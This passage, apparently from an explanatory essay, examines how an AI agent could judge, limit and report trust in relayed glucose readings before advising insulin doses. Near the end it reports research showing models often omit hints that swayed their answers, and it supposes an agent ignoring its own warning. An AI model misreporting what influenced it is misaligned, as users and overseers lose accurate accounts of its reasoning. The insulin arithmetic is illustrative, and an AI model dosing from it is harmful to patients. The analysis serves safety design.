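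In version 3.2, AAPS therefore tested whether a source supplied information about noise. According to AndroidAPS's *Smoothing blood glucose data*, xDrip passed on the noise level when it was connected directly to a Dexcom G6 but not when it read notifications, so xDrip users could allow SMBs at all times only with the direct connection. No FreeStyle Libre system supplied the information, so AAPS did not allow SMBs at all times with any of them, even if the readings were clean.

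Version 3.3, released on 29 December 2024, made both settings available to users of Libre 2 and Libre 3. AndroidAPS's *Σημειώσεις έκδοσης*, the Greek edition of the release notes, specifies that these users need the latest version of xDrip or Juggluco. The change did not fully work at first because of the missing sensor details described earlier. Version 3.4, released a year later, added sensors made by Syai to the trusted sources.

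Whether a source qualifies now appears to depend mainly on the type of sensor and the route its data takes, though the settings still refer to a reliable source "with advanced filtering". The first FreeStyle Libre remains excluded for a different reason: it might repeat old data indefinitely if the sensor failed.

This approach depends on the relaying app describing itself and the sensor correctly. If a modified copy of xDrip labelled a cloud reading as a direct one, AAPS would presumably accept it. The rule also applies to types of sensor, so it can't exclude individual faulty units, such as Abbott's recalled Libre 3 sensors, which gave falsely low readings but belong to a trusted type. The choice of trusted types can also be debatable, since the list includes Dexcom's Stelo, which Dexcom sells in the United States to adults who don't use insulin.

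Even so, unlike a warning, the rule works when nobody is reading the screen, such as overnight. A developer could build the same kind of limit into an agent's dosing tool, so that the tool would reject a reading from a community server regardless of the model's output.

### When a reading is good enough to act on

AAPS's developers drew their line by judgement. A simple formula shows what such a line depends on. Suppose an action has benefit B if the reading is right and does harm H if it is wrong, compared with doing nothing. If p is the probability that the reading is right, acting is worthwhile on average when

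pB > (1 − p)H

which is the same as

p > H / (H + B)

If the harm is 20 times the benefit, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%. The same reading can therefore be good enough for one purpose and not for another. The ratios in this table are illustrative:

| What the agent does with the reading of 200 | Harm divided by benefit | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|
| Shows it, with its source and age | 0.25 | 20% |
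| Advises the user to take 2 units | 4 | 80% |
| Sends 2 units to the pump | 20 | 95% |

Advice has a lower threshold than dosing because the user might notice a mistake. If this user always injects whatever the agent recommends, the two thresholds should be the same.

In the earlier calculation, one report of high glucose through a relay with a 5% error rate gave a 68% probability that glucose was high. That is enough to show the reading but not to recommend or deliver a dose. If a fingerstick with a 2% error rate also shows high glucose, the probability rises to 99%, which passes all three thresholds. The conclusion holds even if there is a 5% chance that the relay is hostile and always reports "high". In that case, the relay's report gives a probability of 52%, and the fingerstick raises it to 98%.

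The threshold also depends on the direction of the error. Suppose the same server reports 50 mg/dL. Eating some sugar could prevent an emergency if the reading is right, but will leave the user's glucose too high for a while if it is wrong. If the harm is a tenth of the benefit, the threshold is only 9%. An agent that ignored everything from an unofficial relay would miss this warning.

For a dose, p has to be the probability that the dose is appropriate. This is usually lower than the probability that glucose is above 180, because the user may still have active insulin.

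### Measuring again, limiting the dose or declining

If the probability is too low, the agent can ask for a second measurement, take a smaller action or decline to act.

A perfect second measurement would let the user take the dose only when it was right, which is worth pB on average. Without it, the user gets either nothing or pB − (1 − p)H, whichever is greater. The measurement therefore adds the smaller of

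pB and (1 − p)H

With a probability of 68% and harm at 20 times the benefit, a fingerstick adds 0.68B, so it is worth doing unless the burden on the user exceeds about two-thirds of the dose's benefit. At 99%, it still adds 0.2B, so even a reading that passes the threshold may deserve a quick check. But the user may be asleep or have no test strips, and a second reading through the same server would add much less.

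A smaller dose can reduce the harm by more than it reduces the benefit. Suppose true glucose is 120 mg/dL and the relay reports 200. By the simple formula, 2 units would lower glucose to 20, which is life-threatening, while 0.4 units would lower it to the target of 100. AAPS limits each SMB to the smallest of three amounts: the background insulin for a set period (30 minutes by default), half the insulin currently required, and the remainder of the user's limit on total active insulin. For someone with a background rate of 0.8 units per hour, the first SMB would be 0.4 units.

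Repeated doses can defeat this limit. If the relay kept reporting 200, AAPS could give four doses of 0.4 units in 15 minutes, even after subtracting the insulin it had already delivered. The total of 1.6 units would be enough to lower a true glucose of 120 to 40. Repeated false high readings also led to the 2019 overdose. An agent therefore needs a limit on the total as well as on each dose. AAPS limits the total, but its fixed maximum for adults is 22 units of active insulin, so the protection depends mostly on the lower limit the user sets. An attacker who knows a limit can also stay under it, as with Trident's payment cap.

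Some systems restrict actions in only one direction. When AAPS detects duplicate glucose readings, it switches to a mode that can reduce insulin when glucose falls but doesn't correct a high reading. *SMB Settings*, for the related app iAPS, describes a check that suspends SMBs (small automatic insulin doses) when the last two readings differ by more than a threshold, with 30% suggested. A jump from 120 to 200 would trigger it. These responses suit insulin because too much usually does harm sooner than too little.

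Declining to recommend any dose also carries risks, since the user's glucose stays high and they may use a calculator that makes no checks. An agent that declines should still show the reading and explain what would resolve the doubt.

Any recommendation also needs an expiry time. In AAPS's open-loop mode, where the user has to approve each change, a suggestion lasts about nine minutes. If the user approves it after that, AAPS sends nothing to the pump. A chat message that recommends 2 units doesn't expire, and the user might read it an hour later.

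### What a trust report should contain

The user can choose between these options only if they know what is doubtful about the reading. A trust report gives an input's origin, path, age, checks and gaps, and how they affect the answer. For the reading of 200, a full report might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Origin | A Dexcom sensor, according to Share; serial number unknown |
| Path | Dexcom app, Dexcom Share, pydexcom, community server, agent |
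| Age | 6 minutes, based on the measurement time in Share |
| Checks passed | Within the sensor's range; unit conversion correct; plausible change over the past hour |
| Checks not possible | Sensor's signature; match with the user's current sensor |
| Unknown steps | When the phone uploaded the reading; whether a model router forwarded it to other routers |
| Effect on the answer | The formula gives 2 units if the reading is right and 0.4 if true glucose is 120; active insulin is unknown, so no dose yet |

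A PROV or FHIR record could supply the path and the times. The last item needs a separate calculation, and it is probably the most useful to the person taking the insulin. If the fingerstick and the relayed reading led to the same dose, most of the other entries wouldn't matter to them.

Few people would read the whole table before an injection. The agent could keep it for another program or a later investigation, and show the user something like this:

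> Your glucose was 200 mg/dL (11.1 mmol/L) six minutes ago, according to Dexcom Share. The reading came through an unofficial server, which can't confirm that it is from your current sensor. Before taking a correction dose, wash your hands, do a fingerstick test, and enter the result along with any insulin you have taken in the past few hours.

Ordinary code should fill in the table, because a model could misstate an age or leave out a relay. The model can then write the message, and the code can check that the message's number, unit and age match the table.

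### Trust annotations for MCP

MCP has a much more limited form of trust report. Since the protocol's March 2025 revision, servers have been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool, according to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The hints indicate whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with outside systems.

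These hints describe a tool, not its individual results. The community glucose server could truthfully mark its tool as read-only and connected to the outside world, but it could not use the hints to show that today's reading is an hour old.

The hints also come from the server, which can supply false ones. During discussion of the original proposal, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers wondered how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The compromise was to make every annotation a hint and require clients to treat it as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. In practice, most clients treat a server as trusted once the user installs it.

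SEP-1913, a proposal by staff at GitHub and OpenAI, would go further. Its author's summary, in the discussion of Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, includes markers for sensitive data, private data and malicious activity, and a field for attribution. The markers would apply to tools, results and single items within a result, and would stay with the data as an agent used it. The attribution field could hold the origin and perhaps the path of a glucose reading, but the summary mentions no field for the reading's age, the checks it had passed or its effect on the answer.

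The four hints are part of the protocol, though many servers don't supply them. SEP-1913 was still a draft in March 2026. kapil8811 offered reference code for it in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*. Model Context Protocol describes an interest group that reviews this and similar proposals but can only make recommendations.

### Evidence tracing and official guidance

Researchers have studied more detailed records of what an agent did. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and proposed a framework that separates the question of which inputs influenced an answer from the question of which inputs support it. Suppose the glucose server's reply includes the remark "running high all week", and the agent recommends a larger dose because of it. The remark influenced the dose but doesn't justify it. A report that only listed the server's reply as a source would hide this difference.

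None of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues catalogued tests the whole chain from an agent's inputs to its final answer. They built their collection by following citations from 15 starting works, so they may have missed relevant work. They also note that research on enforcing rules while an agent runs relies heavily on preprints. Their framework is a proposal for researchers, and agent developers have no common format based on it.

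Government guidance recommends similar records. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written jointly by security agencies from four countries, advises organisations to trace where their data came from and log its path through an AI system. It also recommends a signed, append-only record of changes, with each change signed by the person who made it. Under this advice, xDrip's change from 209 to 200 would need its own signed entry. The guidance is for organisations that run AI systems, and a volunteer who maintains a glucose server is unlikely to follow it.

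The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, deals with agents more directly. The agencies advise that agents consider how far to trust each data source, show where the key parts of a response came from, and by default stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent that calculates insulin doses would fall outside that limit even with an excellent trust report.

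For high-stakes actions, the agencies recommend agreement among several agents as well as human approval. If all the agents read 200 from the same server, their agreement is another form of double counting, so the person who approves the dose would still need a fingerstick result.

None of this guidance is binding, and neither document sets a format for telling a user about a source. An agent could follow both and still tell the user only that the reading is "from Dexcom".

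### Do people use these notices?

Some evidence suggests that wording affects how much users rely on an AI's answers. In a 2024 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

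People seem much less likely to follow up a source themselves. The Pew Research Center found that 900 US adults whose browsing it analysed in March 2025 clicked a link inside Google's AI summaries on only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Most searches matter less than an insulin dose, so people might check more often when their health depends on it. Still, a trust report that relies on users to open a link and examine the data's path will probably fail for most of them. Directly asking for a fingerstick seems more promising, though neither study tested this.

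Developers have given users few chances to respond to trust information. According to Model Context Protocol, no MCP client displays a tool's hints when it asks the user to approve an action. The closest evidence of how users might respond comes from GitHub, where about 17% of users turn on a read-only mode. This shows some demand for simple limits, but not whether people would read an explanation of a source.

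### Do models report their sources faithfully?

A model's account of what influenced its answer may be inaccurate. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models exam questions with hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models may disclose such influences more often, but a model's own account of its sources is still weak evidence without another check.

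A model could also make the opposite mistake of accurately warning the user about an unreliable server and then ignoring that warning when it recommends a dose. GPT-5.4 might do this, since in the earlier tests it recognised the more reliable source but hardly used this in its choices. The Australian Cyber Security Centre adds that agents with tools may still draw on what they learned in training, often without making this clear. If the glucose server failed to reply, an agent might fill in a typical value, and the user would need to know that it didn't come from a sensor.

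Software can repeat the calculation with a different reading, as suggested earlier, and record how the dose changes, so the report of that effect doesn't have to depend on the model's description of its own reasoning.

### Warning fatigue, false precision and responsibility

People stop reading warnings that appear too often. In a 2006 review of drug safety alerts in prescribing software, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. A sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day. If the agent attached a notice to each one because the server was unofficial, the user would soon ignore the notice about a frozen reading too. Interrupting the user for only 1% of readings would mean about three interruptions a day.

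In March 2025, AAPS's developers cut the number of reminders about new versions. According to AndroidAPS, the app now reminds users once a week when an expiry date is at least 28 days away, then every three days, and daily only in the last two weeks. It waits until after noon to avoid disturbing anyone at night. The same release replaced the 60-day and 90-day grace periods described earlier with a single expiry date, after which AAPS stops adding insulin to correct high glucose. An agent could likewise interrupt the user only for doubts that would change the dose, and leave the rest in a report that the user can open.

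A numerical trust score creates a different problem, because it can look more exact than the evidence behind it. The 68% figure for the glucose reading assumes that the relay is wrong 5% of the time. It would be 84% with an error rate of 2%, and 50% with an error rate of 10%. Nobody has measured the error rate of a typical community server well enough to know which of these rates to use.

It can also be unclear what a score refers to. In a change request to HL7, a reviewer of a draft health data standard asked whether its trust codes described the sender's relationship with the receiver or with the person who created the data. The reviewer also asked whether the codes would multiply as data passed from one party to the next. The same questions would apply to a glucose reading labeled "Trust: 0.7".

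Plain facts avoid some of this, since a user or another program can check a statement like "six minutes old, no signature, no fingerstick". But facts alone may be harder for agents to use. Trusted Shops' *ADR-010* (2026), a design document from a company that certifies online shops, describes an interface for AI agents that originally followed the principle "facts, not scores". The company had avoided free text because of the risk of prompt injection, but it later added a summary with a recommendation and reasons because agents had performed better with one in its e-commerce experiments. For glucose readings, the agent's own software could write the summary from the facts, so that an unofficial server could not supply a recommendation in its own favor.

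The strongest objection is that a notice can shift responsibility to the person least able to take it on. A developer who writes "unofficial source, use at your own risk" warns the user but doesn't make the glucose reading any safer to use. Most people with diabetes have no way to judge whether pydexcom handles time zones correctly. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to define in their policies who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns its risks, but a volunteer project may have no organisation that could accept either role.

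AAPS also requires a lot of its users, but it includes training through a series of learning objectives. Users can't turn on fully automatic dosing until the seventh objective or SMBs until the ninth. Someone who installs a glucose server for a general-purpose agent usually gets no such training, so the agent should ask them only for things they can do, such as a fingerstick test or a list of recent injections. The developer has to handle the units, the time zone and the age limit before the agent offers any advice.
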